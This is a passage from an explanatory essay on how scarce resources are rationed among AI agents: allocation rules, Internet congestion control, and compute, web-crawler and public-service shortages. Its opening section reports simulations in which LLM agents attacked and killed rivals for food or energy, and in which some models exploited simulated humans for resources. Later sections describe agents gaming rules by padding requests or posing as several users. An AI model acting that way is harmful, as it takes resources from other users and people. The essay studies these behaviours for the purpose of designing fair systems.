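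The set-up encouraged attacks in several ways. The instructions told agents that they could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, and every reply form had a space for naming a target. An attacker received everything the victim had, which is the rule that rewards attackers most in the five-agent example. Here it would double the attacker's energy and let it stand still for another 20 steps. The researchers found similar behaviour with milder wording, such as "attack" alone. They did not run the same two-agent test with plenty of food, so it is unclear how much of the aggression came from scarcity. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash also attacked at times in a larger simulation that did contain food.

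Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied the level of scarcity. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared a small grid, and each needed a set amount of food per turn. Pasichnyk raised this amount from 2 units to 7 while keeping the food supply the same. Attacks became less common as food became scarcer.

| Food each agent needs per turn | Agents the supply can feed | Attacks | Trades | Turns played |
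|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 12 | 76 and 85 | 11 and 12 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 63 | 12 | 60 |
| 5 | 4 | 61 | 29 | 60 |
| 6 | 4 | 39 | 16 | 58 |
| 7 | 3 | 19 | 8 | 20 |

Most of the decline in attacks occurred because the agents died sooner, as Pasichnyk acknowledges, so it isn't good evidence that scarcity reduces aggression. At the highest level of need, the agents took only 201 actions, of which 9.5% were attacks. At the lowest level, they took 648, of which about 12% or 13% were attacks, so they were about as aggressive per action at both extremes. Most levels also had only one run.

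None of these runs began with enough food either. The eight food sites together produced 24 units per turn, but the sixteen agents needed 32, or 2 each. The experiment compares moderate with severe scarcity, and doesn't show what the same agents would do if food were plentiful.

Pasichnyk found no attacks in one further run, where agents needed just 2 units of food per turn and could reproduce. He attributes this to agents competing for mates instead of survival. He may be right, but he also changed the size of the grid, gave the agents different roles and let them send messages, so the cause can't be identified from a single run. The result suggests that what else agents can do can matter a lot, even when each agent needs the same amount of food.

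The agents' goals matter as well. In *The Energy Society*, switching from a competitive to a cooperative setting led agents to donate to others that had shut down, and sometimes the donors shut down as a result. Rehm's lawmaking agents are better evidence that scarcity plays some part, because they almost stopped proposing exile once they had a treasury, though exiling a member also left more food for the rest.

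To separate these influences, an experiment would have to vary the food supply and the reward for attacking independently of each other. Some groups would have plenty of food and others too little. At each level of supply, the victim's food would go to the attacker in some cases and to nobody in others. Scarcity is unlikely to explain everything, because in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) some models exploited simulated humans for resources up to 36 times in a single run even when resources were abundant.

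## How allocation rules work and where they fail

An operator often can't end a shortage, but it can choose the allocation rule that determines who goes short. The table lists the six main rules. Here, gaming a rule means getting more from it than its designer intended, for example by overstating a request.

| Rule | What the operator must know | What the rule aims for | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
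| Equal quota | The number of users | The same limit for everyone | Pose as several users |
| Max-min fair share | The number of users and each one's request | As much as possible for whoever has least | Pose as several users |
| Price or auction | Total demand at each price, or the bids | The highest total value, measured in money | Bid low to keep the price down |
| Queue | The order of arrival | Service in that order | Arrive early and often |
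| Lottery | Who is eligible | An equal chance for everyone | Enter several times |
| Voluntary back-off | Nothing, but agents need a sign of overload | Demand within capacity | Don't back off |

### Quotas and fair shares

Suppose five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power and want 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 units, or 24 in total. An equal quota limits each agent to 4 units. Since the limit doesn't depend on what anyone asks for, an agent gains nothing by exaggerating. But the agents then use only 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 17 units, so three sit idle even though the two largest users need more.

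A max-min fair share gives the units that small users don't need to agents that want more. With 20 units and five agents, the operator starts by offering each agent 4 units. Three agents want only 2, 3 and 4 units, so they get those amounts in full. The remaining 11 units are split equally between the other two agents, which get 5.5 each. Both want more than that, but no units are left, so the final allocation is 2, 3, 4, 5.5 and 5.5. An agent that wants more can now get it only by taking units from an agent that has the same amount or less.

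Under this rule, an agent has no reason to lie about its demand unless it can resell or hoard what it doesn't need. The agent that wants 8 units could claim to want 100 and would still get 5.5. If the agent that wants 3 claimed 8, it would receive about 4.7, but it has no use for the extra 1.7. That false claim would still hurt the two largest users, whose shares would also fall to about 4.7, and the agent has no strong reason to make sure its claims are accurate.

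Cutting every request by the same fraction would be much worse, though it sounds just as fair. With 24 units requested and 20 available, each agent would get five-sixths of its request, so an agent that wants 7 would get 5.8. If it claimed 9.2 instead, it would get the full 7. Once every agent pads its request, the operator can no longer tell from the requests who needs what. The overloaded server in *Emergent Risks* used a harsher version of this rule, and its agents also did best by asking for too much.

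### Why one price can be enough

Neither of these rules considers how much the units are worth to each user. Suppose the operator wants to maximise total value:

maximise u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ C.

Here uᵢ(xᵢ) is the value in dollars of xᵢ units to agent i's user, and C is the capacity. The operator seems to need every user's value function, which users may not want to reveal or even be able to write down. Instead, it can charge a price p per unit and let each agent maximise

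uᵢ(xᵢ) − pxᵢ.

This splits one large problem into n small ones. Each agent buys until a little more would be worth p to its user. Since the last bit is worth the same to every buyer, moving some of the resource from one to another can't raise the total value. The operator only has to find the price at which the agents together buy C units.

For example, suppose five agents share 20 units of computing, and agent i values xᵢ units at uᵢ = wᵢ log xᵢ dollars, using the natural logarithm, with weights wᵢ of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. A little more computing is worth wᵢ/xᵢ dollars per unit to agent i. It buys until that value falls to the price p, which happens at wᵢ/p units, so total demand is 10/p. The agents want only 10 units at $1 each and 25 at 40 cents. At 50 cents they want exactly 20, and they get 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6. Moving a unit from an agent with 6 to an agent with 2 would cost the first about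 55 cents and benefit the second by only about 41 cents.

The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a scheme of this kind for communication links in 1997. As Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, describe it, each user names a payment, and the operator sets the price by dividing total payments by capacity. In the example, the agents pay $1, $1, $2, $3 and $3, which comes to $10 for 20 units. The proof that this maximises total value depends on several assumptions:

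- More of the resource is always worth something, but each extra unit is worth no more than the last.
- Users measure value in money.
- Each user treats the price as fixed, ignoring its own effect on it.
- A user's value depends only on that user's own share.

The first assumption fails for jobs that are useless unless they finish. Suppose two agents each need all 20 units for a job worth $30. At any price below $1.50 per unit, they want 40 units together, and above it they want none. The operator would have to pick a winner some other way, such as an auction or a draw.

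The price rule also comes closer to the fair share when extra units lose their value faster. *TCP Congestion Control*, a set of Princeton lecture slides, gives a family of value functions with a parameter α that controls how quickly that value falls. Logarithms correspond to α = 1. With α = 2 and the same weights, the shares in the example become 2.9, 2.9, 4.1, 5.0 and 5.0, and as α increases they all approach 4. A price would therefore produce max-min fairness if people cared a great deal about their first few units and hardly at all about the rest.

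One price still works if congestion slows everyone down instead of hitting a hard limit. In the notation used earlier, agent i's payoff is then uᵢ(xᵢ, X), where X is total use. Whichever agent adds a unit, it raises X by the same amount and causes the same total delay. The operator can charge everyone the cost of that delay. (Strictly, each agent should get a small discount for the part of the delay that it suffers itself.)

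### Why one price fails when agents target rivals

Now suppose agent 4 can corrupt half of agent 5's output without using any of the server's capacity. Agent 5's value for x₅ units falls to

3 log(x₅/2) = 3 log x₅ − 3 log 2,

which is a loss of about $2.08. But one more unit is still worth 3/x₅ to agent 5, so it still buys 6 units at 50 cents. The price stays the same, as do all five shares. Agent 4 pays nothing for the attack because the attack used no units. Doubling the price would halve everyone's use of the server but leave corrupting a rival's work free.

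If agent 4 knocked agent 5 out entirely, the price would drop to 35 cents and agent 4's $3 would buy 8.6 units instead of 6. Pricing therefore gives agents a reason to attack each other, as equal division does.

The operator could charge for the corruption itself. The right charge would be $2.08 when agent 5 is the victim but 69 cents when agent 1 is, because agent 1 has less to lose. In general, the harm can differ for every pair of attacker and victim, so five agents would need up to 20 charges for each type of attack. To set them, the operator would need to know who had attacked whom and how much the victim had lost, and the victim would have an incentive to exaggerate. The Princeton slides list "coupled" value functions, in which one user's value can depend on another's share, as an extension of the basic model.

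### Strategic bidding and unequal wealth

A single agent among thousands can reasonably ignore its effect on the price, but one of five can't. In Kelly's scheme, a larger payment buys more units but also raises the price of all the units the agent was already buying. An agent that takes this into account stops buying when

uᵢ′(xᵢ)(1 − xᵢ/C) = p,

where uᵢ′ is the value per unit of a little more. The larger its share, the more it holds back. If all five agents bid this way, their payments fall from $10 to about $7.67, and the shares become 2.3, 2.3, 4.1, 5.6 and 5.6. The small users gain a little from the large users' caution. Total value falls by only 4 cents, from about $14.91.

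The loss can be larger, but Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that total value never falls below three-quarters of the maximum. An extreme case shows this limit. One large agent values every unit at $1, and a crowd of tiny agents value them at 50 cents. Total value would be highest, at $20, if the large agent got all 20 units. But once it has 10, the formula gives $1 × (1 − 10/20), or 50 cents. That equals the price, so the agent stops there. The crowd takes the other 10 units, and total value is $10 + $5 = $15.

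Agents that cooperate can also hold the price down. If all five cut their payments by 90%, each gets the same share as before and the operator collects $1 instead of $10. The operator loses revenue, but no computing is wasted. The arrangement may not last, since any one agent could then raise its bid and take a much larger share for very little money.

Unequal wealth is a deeper problem because it affects honest bidders too. A weight of 3 may mean that a user has an urgent job, or just that the user is rich. If the two agents with weight 3 are making cartoons for rich users and an agent with weight 1 is helping a poor student meet a deadline, pricing still splits the resource 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6. This split maximises total value in dollars, but a dollar means much less to a rich user than to a poor one.

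### Queues and lotteries

The only information a queue requires is a record of who came first. It isn't designed to serve the people who value the resource most, although a tedious wait discourages those who don't care much. That filter works poorly with AI agents because waiting is almost no burden to them. A first-come-first-served rule instead rewards speed and persistence, as in the gym's polling race.

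A lottery removes the advantage of speed by giving each of N users a C/N chance of one of C places, and it doesn't rely on the agents to randomise their own requests. The gym's draw did this for ten users and six places, but it worked because each member had one entry. If one member enters under five names, making fourteen names in all, that member's chance of getting in rises from 60% to about 97%, and everyone else's falls to about 43%. The member with five entries wins 2.1 places on average but can use only one.

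Economists also call Kelly's rule a "raffle", according to Johari and Tsitsiklis, because each person's share of the prize matches their share of the money paid in. If the gym sold tickets for its draw, entering under five names would be no better than buying five tickets under one name, but rich members could buy more tickets.

### Voluntary restraint on the Internet

The Internet is the largest test of whether computer programs will voluntarily limit their use of a shared resource. It carries data in small packets, which switches pass from link to link. When packets arrive faster than a link can carry them, they wait in a queue. Nagle (1985) pointed out in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* that if a switch sends packets on in order of arrival, the computer that sends the most packets gets the most capacity.

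Nagle also showed that more storage would not solve the problem. Each packet has a limited lifetime. If a switch with unlimited storage is overloaded for long enough, its queue grows until packets spend nearly their whole lifetime in it. Those that leave have one unit of lifetime left, which runs out at the next switch. The first link then runs at full capacity, but no packets reach their destination.

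Nagle compared this to the tragedy of the commons and considered three types of solution. Voluntary cooperation can work in small groups but tends to break down in larger ones. Orders from an authority work when good behaviour is easy to monitor. Brazil, for example, had banned devices that rapidly redialled failed telephone calls. But Nagle thought good behaviour would be hard to define for a computer on a network, so he preferred to change the rules to reward restraint.

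He proposed giving each computer its own queue at the switch and taking one packet from each queue in turn. A computer that floods the switch then delays only its own packets, and each computer's best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting. The switch skips empty queues, so heavy users get the capacity that light users leave, much as in the max-min procedure. The scheme does favour computers that send larger packets, because each turn is one packet regardless of size. Demers, Keshav and Shenker developed the idea in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (1989) and found that it had several important advantages over first come, first served.

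In October 1986, network congestion cut the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced part of the problem to the sending software, which added to the congestion by resending packets that were only late. Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels changed this software but not the switches. Under their rule, a sender halves the number of packets it keeps in transit when one goes missing, and otherwise adds one per round trip. If it has to resend the same packet several times, it waits exponentially longer between attempts.

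Halving and then adding also tends to even out the shares. Suppose two connections can have a combined 20 packets in transit, and one has 15 while the other has 5. When packets go missing, both connections halve their share, to 7.5 and 2.5, and then each grows by 5, to 12.5 and 7.5. The gap has fallen from 10 packets to 5, and the next round of losses halves it again.

Jacobson tested the change with four transfers over one link. With the old software, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, one transfer got almost nothing, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the whole link, but two of them got 8 kilobytes per second while the other two got 4.5. Jacobson concluded that senders can protect the link's capacity but cannot ensure fair shares, because only the switch has information about all the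 traffic.

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that rules of this type can act as a price system. Signs of congestion serve as the price, and senders that respond to them settle at shares much like those in the logarithmic example. But a sender can ignore these signs. Suppose two connections have 10 packets each and one ignores losses. By the next loss, it has 12.5 packets and the other has 7.5. By the loss after that, the split is 14.4 to 5.6, and the connection that responds to losses eventually ends up with almost nothing.

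By the late 1990s, more programs were sending data without backing off. Floyd and Fall (1999) argued in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* that it was no longer practical to rely on every developer to include back-off. They simulated three connections that used Jacobson's kind of back-off and one stream that did not. When the link handled data first come, first served, the stream took all the capacity it tried to use and shut the others out. When the four took turns, the stream was held to about 25% of the link, its equal share.

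But taking turns did not always prevent waste. In another simulation, three streams that never backed off shared a link with one connection that did. The streams then had to pass through a second link with only 9% of the first one's capacity, so most of their packets crossed the first link but could not get through the second. Useful traffic on the first link fell to 10% of its capacity under first come, first served, and reached only 35% with turn-taking. That 35% is roughly the 25% that went to the connection that backed off plus the 9% that could get through the second link. Turn-taking gave all four a fair share of the first link, but the three streams wasted most of theirs. The same could happen to AI agents whose jobs need several services in a row, if each service divides its own capacity fairly but has no information about the next.

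Floyd and Fall wanted switches to identify high-volume senders that ignored congestion and limit their bandwidth. A well-behaved connection should roughly halve its sending rate when the share of lost packets rises fourfold. One suggested test would flag a sender if its losses rose more than fourfold but its rate stayed above 90% of its earlier level. Giving these senders less than a normal share would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also risk punishing innocent ones.

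They argued that the incentive had to come from the network because users have no information about whom they are competing with. The villagers who shared a pasture in Törbel could see whose cows were on it, but computers sharing a link can't identify their competitors, and neither can ten booking agents that have never exchanged a message.

In *Beyond TCP-Friendliness* (1999), Legout and Biersack preferred to design for selfish users from the start, with fair scheduling throughout the network. Floyd and Fall doubted that approach because it encourages senders to always keep packets in their queues, whether or not the packets will arrive. They also called relying on pricing alone a risky gamble.

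Voluntary back-off still has a better record than game theory might suggest. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* gives it part of the credit for the Internet's success, and describes later versions that detect congestion from growing delays as well as lost packets. It probably helped that the rule came with the operating system, so most people never chose how their computer responded to congestion. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, warned that fair sharing depended on every connection using compatible rules. That condition may be harder to meet with AI agents, since a user can override an agent's default back-off by telling it to keep trying until it succeeds.

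### One user, many names

Any rule that gives something to each user depends on being able to count users. In the max-min example, the agent that wants 8 units would gain nothing by claiming to want 100, but it would gain by posing as two agents that want 4 each. The rule would then divide the resource among six apparent agents, giving them 2, 3, 3.75, 3.75, 3.75 and 3.75 units. The dishonest agent would get two of the 3.75-unit shares, raising its total from 5.5 units to 7.5, while the agent that wants 7 would drop from 5.5 to 3.75.

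Nagle noticed that a computer could do this to his switch by putting many false source addresses on its packets. He called it an attack on the network, unlikely to happen by accident, and set it aside as a security problem. His queues could remove the benefit of greed only if something else made the addresses reliable.

False names can also weaken voluntary back-off. Floyd and Fall describe programs that split one connection into several. When a packet goes missing, only the connection that lost it halves its rate, so a program with four connections slows by an eighth instead of a half. A switch can counter this by grouping traffic by source and destination, unless the source addresses are false.

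A fixed price per unit works even if the operator can't identify its users, provided they pay. An agent that pays 50 cents a unit for 6 units spends $3, whether it buys them under one name or ten. But pricing favours those with more money, while quotas, fair shares and lotteries can treat rich and poor alike if the operator has reliable identities.

### Markets for AI agents

One possible solution is an auction in which every user starts with the same amount of a special currency. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose this for AI agents in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper. They draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair division of resources. Agents would bid on their users' behalf for things like computing power, access to private datasets and high-priority slots for their tasks, but would not be for sale themselves.

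The aim is to pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and there are ten hours of processor time and ten priority slots to divide. Ana values an hour at 3 points and a slot at 1, while Ben values an hour at 1 and a slot at 3. If each hour and each slot costs 10 credits, Ana buys all the hours and Ben buys all the slots. Each values their own purchases at 30 points and the other's at 10, so neither would prefer to swap. An equal split of the hours and slots would have given each of them 20 points.

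The benefit comes from agents' different tastes. If there is only one resource and credits can't buy anything else, every agent spends its whole budget and gets the same amount. The five agents with weights 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 would get 4 units each, as under an equal quota, and total value would be about $1.05 less than with an ordinary price. Tomašev and colleagues call this type of loss the "price of fairness". Letting agents save credits might reduce it, since a user with an urgent job next week could spend fewer credits this week.

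In one example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The one that gives way receives credits from the other and can spend them on something its user cares about more. This seems better than drawing lots if people's priorities differ, but the assistants would have to understand those priorities well enough to bid sensibly.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or make better use of what it buys. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that stronger AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. The size of this advantage probably depends on the allocation rule. In Kelly's scheme, if one of the agents with weight 3 anticipates its effect on the price and the other four don't, it gains only about 12 cents. Open-ended bargaining leaves much more room for skill, so simpler mechanisms may be fairer to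 people with weaker agents.

The currency also brings back both sides of the trade-off. If users can buy credits with dollars, the rich can start with more, and if users can open several accounts, one person can collect several budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest oversight of currency exchanges and mention credentials and registration for agents, mainly to stop wider markets from disrupting local ones. To keep budgets equal, though, the credits would have to go to verified people instead of registered agents, since one user can run many agents.

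*A Survey of Smart Data Pricing* (2012) describes a 1998 proposal for software agents that would bid for network capacity on their users' behalf, deciding how much each user should pay. One drawback was the work of installing the agents and running servers to recalculate everyone's share at short intervals. That is probably less of an obstacle for users who already have an AI agent.

*Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes an auction platform where teams of agents would compete for tasks that people want done, modelled on the instant auctions that sell online advertising space. The scarce resource here is the customers' business, so giving the agents equal budgets would not make the outcome fair to the customers.

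Any auction run by agents leaves out people who don't have an agent or don't want one, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. A gym could keep two of its six places for members who book by telephone. But that would be a quota again, and the gym would need a way to tell whether the caller was a person.

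## Rationing AI agents in practice

AI has recently strained the limited capacity of companies that sell access to language models, websites and public offices. The agents involved rarely interact directly, but their requests add up, and whoever runs the service has to decide whose requests to delay, charge more for or leave unanswered.

### Computing power

AI companies measure computing work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An agent that spends an hour writing software uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. OpenAI's API, through which other companies' programs use its models, handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by late March 2026, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Not all of the growth came from agents,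 but the story describes a sharp rise in demand for them over the same months.

Anthropic had trouble keeping up with demand. Its Claude API worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for nearly 23 hours. Software companies typically promise 99.99%, which would have allowed about 13 minutes of downtime. One customer, the software company Retool, moved its agent product to OpenAI even though its chief executive preferred Anthropic's model.

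In late March, Anthropic cut the number of tokens that subscribers could use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. It also temporarily doubled allowances outside busy hours, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Moving a job from the morning to midnight reduces the load on servers at busy times without reducing the total work done. The cut hurt people who couldn't move their work. The restricted hours are 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York and 1 to 7 p.m. in London, when many people are at their desks. One customer complained of reaching the limit in 45 minutes after weeks of never reaching it.

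Other companies changed their pricing or limited use. In early April, OpenAI switched its business pricing for Codex, its coding agent, from a flat rate per message to a charge per token. Under a flat rate, a message that starts a two-hour job costs the same as a quick question, so users have no financial reason to keep jobs small. Windsurf, another coding product, introduced daily and weekly quotas and sold extra capacity. GitHub set new limits on its Copilot assistant, and users who reached them had to wait or switch to a different model.

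A weekly quota can't prevent overload by itself. Suppose 100 subscribers each have a weekly allowance of 70 units, and the servers can deliver 2,000 units in any five hours. The subscribers can use at most 7,000 units a week, about a tenth of what the servers could deliver. But if 50 of them try to use their whole allowance on Monday morning, they need 3,500 units within five hours, which is more than the servers can deliver. Capping each person at 20 units per five hours prevents this, because all 100 subscribers together can then use at most 2,000.

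OpenAI dropped its five-hour usage limit for ChatGPT Plus subscribers for several weeks in summer 2026, leaving only a weekly one. It restored the five-hour limit on 25 August, partly to manage demand and partly to stop newcomers from accidentally using up a week's allowance in one session, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Restores 5-Hour Codex, Work Limits For ChatGPT Plus Users* (2026). Subscribers to the more expensive plans, at $100 or $200 a month, remained exempt.

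OpenAI had also begun letting Codex users save a reset of their limit for later, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kicks off the AI price wars with flexible rate-limit resets* describes. But OpenAI can't save the computing time for those resets, so if many people use them in the same busy hour, they can create the peak that the limit was supposed to prevent.

### Adding supply instead

Anthropic's peak-hour restriction on its coding agent lasted only about six weeks. On 6 May, the company removed it and doubled the agent's five-hour limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes these changes to new computing capacity, including a whole SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The announcement doesn't mention whether the restriction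 had reduced outages, so it is hard to tell how well the rationing worked.

Few operators could afford this solution. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX commit it to spending up to $120.5 billion under terms that run into 2029. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, although it was growing very quickly.

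The shortage continued into autumn. The cost of renting an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, another Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 160% rise since January for the newer H200. That figure comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which cites the price tracker Ornn.

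Cloud companies also began to require contracts of several years, often with as much as 30% of the cost upfront and sometimes a guarantor. These terms exclude small customers even when they can afford the hourly price. One startup needed 120 chips for two months and couldn't find a suitable contract, so its backer, Y Combinator, set up a shared cluster for the companies it funds. Some companies also hoard capacity, signing up for more than they need in case they can't get it later, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

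Even a rich company doesn't allocate everything by price. Google has a formal process for dividing computing power among its research projects, but its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it for work he considers important, according to people familiar with the matter.

However, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT, Codex Usage Limits As Fundraising Plans Reportedly Shrink* reports that the price of a million tokens had dropped to about 59 cents by 20 October, down 35% since the end of June. This is weak evidence that computing power had become plentiful, because chip rents were still high. The price could also have fallen because customers had switched to cheaper models, or because AI companies were accepting lower margins to win business from each other.

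OpenAI's next change was to give Plus, Pro and Business subscribers a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex from December 2026, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT paid plans get combined Codex usage limit from December*. An agent's coding job could then use up the allowance its user had wanted for research. OpenAI exempted its fast "Instant" chats, so ordinary conversation could continue even if an agent used up the allowance. It also said most people wouldn't have to wait more often than before. But TechRadar's *Worst decision ever by OpenAI* points out that customers couldn't check this, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the size of the new allowance.

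### Crawlers and websites

AI companies can at least bill their users, but websites have a harder time billing automated visitors. Much of a website's automated traffic comes from crawlers, which download pages in bulk, often to collect text and images for training AI models. Crawlers make few decisions and hardly count as AI agents, but they strain a site's capacity as agents do.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, said its bandwidth use for multimedia downloads had risen 50% since January 2024, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*. The foundation attributed the increase largely to programs collecting images for AI models, in an explanation reprinted by The Signpost (2025), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors. The foundation's servers can handle a sudden rush of readers after a major event, but steady crawler traffic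 leaves less capacity for such surges.

Page views understate the burden that crawlers impose. *Robots all the way down*, by jsr6720, quotes the foundation's finding that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. On average, a bot's page view generated about three and a half times as much of this traffic as a person's.

The difference comes from caching. Slides from the Wikimedia Foundation describe two primary data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of recently requested pages. Readers tend to request the same popular pages, so a cache can often supply them. A crawler that downloads everything also requests obscure pages that no cache holds, and the primary data centres have to supply those. A quota based on page counts would therefore treat a reader and a crawler the same, even though the crawler costs much more to serve.

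Wikimedia's engineers constantly have to block crawlers before they disrupt the site for readers. This takes staff time, and the foundation also spends money on extra servers that it could have spent on something else. Its figures measure the load from crawlers but not how much blocking reduces it.

Websites can also set a request limit, which restricts how many pages one internet address can download in a given time. A crawler can get round the limit by using many addresses. A stricter limit would slow such a crawler down, but it could also lock out a university whose students share one address.

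With proof of work, the visitor's computer must solve a small puzzle before it gets the page. Suppose each puzzle takes one second. A reader who opens twenty pages loses twenty seconds, and more on an old phone. A crawler that downloads ten million pages needs about 2,800 hours of processor time, which costs about $140 at 5 cents an hour, an expense an AI company would hardly notice. Proof of work may deter crawlers that are careless or run on very small budgets, but it is a poor way to make a wealthy operator pay for what its crawler uses.

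With payment per crawl, a site charges crawlers directly for each page. It could set a low price for pages in its cache and a higher one for the rest, so that crawlers bear the cost they impose. But a crawler pays only if it identifies itself, so the site would still have to detect and block crawlers that pretend to be a person's browser. Otherwise, the charge would fall mainly on honest companies.

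### Requests to public services

Public offices face a flood of text rather than downloads. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* reports that supporters of a go-kart track at risk of losing its lease used AI to help write 3,682 submissions. The track's operator boasted that council staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. That is fewer than 8,000 words a day, which most people can read in under an hour. Either the 45 days included sorting and recording the submissions or the operator exaggerated, but a council still can't easily ignore that many submissions.

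Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, say agentic flooding occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, because most can now use tools such as web search. In 87% of their cases, a language model helped write the text. People nearly always handled the rest of the process themselves, and the researchers found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own.

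Schmitz and colleagues searched for cases in 12 countries and found 84 in 11 of them. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement by officials or a reputable outside source blaming AI for the change. Fewer than one in twenty of the 2,288 services they considered met all three. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

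In one case, the caseload at social courts in Germany rose 55% in 2025. Some of the courts attributed the rise largely to AI, and some letters to the courts were more than 4,000 pages long. But the dataset can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures for demand over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have independently made the same mistake. That may overstate how independent the officials are, since they read similar news and may find AI a convenient explanation for a backlog. Australia's government, for example, cited AI-generated requests when it considered charging for access to official documents. The method of collecting cases may also have favoured positive results. Language models prompted to look for agentic flooding did much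 of the searching, and one person made the final decisions. However, the strict conditions probably excluded many real cases where nobody had publicly blamed AI.

Easier applications may also increase demand, as has happened without AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

### Which services are at risk

Schmitz and colleagues propose a risk matrix of thirteen factors to help governments prepare. Likelihood factors include how capable and affordable agents are, how easily they can use the service, how much effort an application used to take and how much the applicant stands to gain. Severity factors concern the service's spare capacity and what happens when it tries to respond. A service will struggle more if the law requires it to process every request, or if its budget depends on many eligible people not applying.

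By this reasoning, courts and tax offices are most at risk, because a successful claim can be worth a lot of money and claims used to be hard to make, which kept their number down. A service that accepts one short form per person each year is safer. The matrix is based mostly on theory and past surges, and nobody has yet tested how well it predicts flooding.

The right remedy depends on the type of flooding. Requests became both more numerous and more complex in 42 of the 84 cases, only more complex in 34, and only more numerous in 8. A limit on the number of requests per person would therefore do nothing about the problem in 34 cases. A maximum length might help with a 4,000-page letter, although a court may not be free to impose one.

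Governments responded explicitly in just over half the cases. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools, for example to analyse comments in British planning consultations or detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 14 they made submission harder, and Japanese authorities blocked some comments by internet address. Schmitz and colleagues expect such responses to stop most flooding, but they base this on earlier surges in demand and didn't measure whether the new responses worked.

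They also think an acute breakdown of services is unlikely, and are more worried about what governments will do to avoid running out of capacity. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* makes their conclusion sound more alarming, reporting a warning that authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly.

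### Fees and equal access

A fee is quick to introduce wherever a payment system exists, but it changes who can apply. Suppose an appeal used to take ten hours to write and now takes one. A fee high enough to offset the nine hours saved could bring the number of appeals back to its old level, but the appeals would come from different people. Someone who is out of work may have the time to write an appeal but be unable to pay the fee, while someone with a good salary who never had time to appeal could now pay it and let an agent write the letter.

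The old system wasn't fair either. It kept out people who couldn't understand the rules or write a convincing legal argument, and AI can help those people most. A fee could take that help away from the poorest of them just as they gained it. Charging people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places.

An office could return the fee to successful applicants. If the fee is $40, someone with an 80% chance of success loses $8 on average, while someone with a 10% chance loses $36. This discourages weak applications much more than strong ones. But a person who doesn't have $40 can't apply, however strong their case, and to waive the fee for people on low incomes, the office would have to check their incomes.

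The Netherlands adopted a narrower reform to deal with bulk objections to property valuations. It stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of requests, which gave them less reason to file so many. Homeowners could still object, although some may have lost help they relied on.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend connecting the most exposed services to digital identity systems, so that software can limit how many requests each person makes. The limit would work for rich and poor alike if everyone had a digital identity. But Schmitz and colleagues also list identity checks among the barriers that governments have used to suppress demand, and such barriers tend to deter people with poor digital skills. An office that requires a digital identity would need to offer these people another way to apply, which agents might also try to use.

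Expanding the service would avoid much of this trade-off. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO, also calls for redesigning public services to handle higher demand. But redesign can take years, while a fee can start almost immediately. More staff or better software may not be enough. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helps more eligible people claim, processing their applications faster only makes the budget run short sooner.

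### How the three resources differ

| | Computing power | Websites | Public services |
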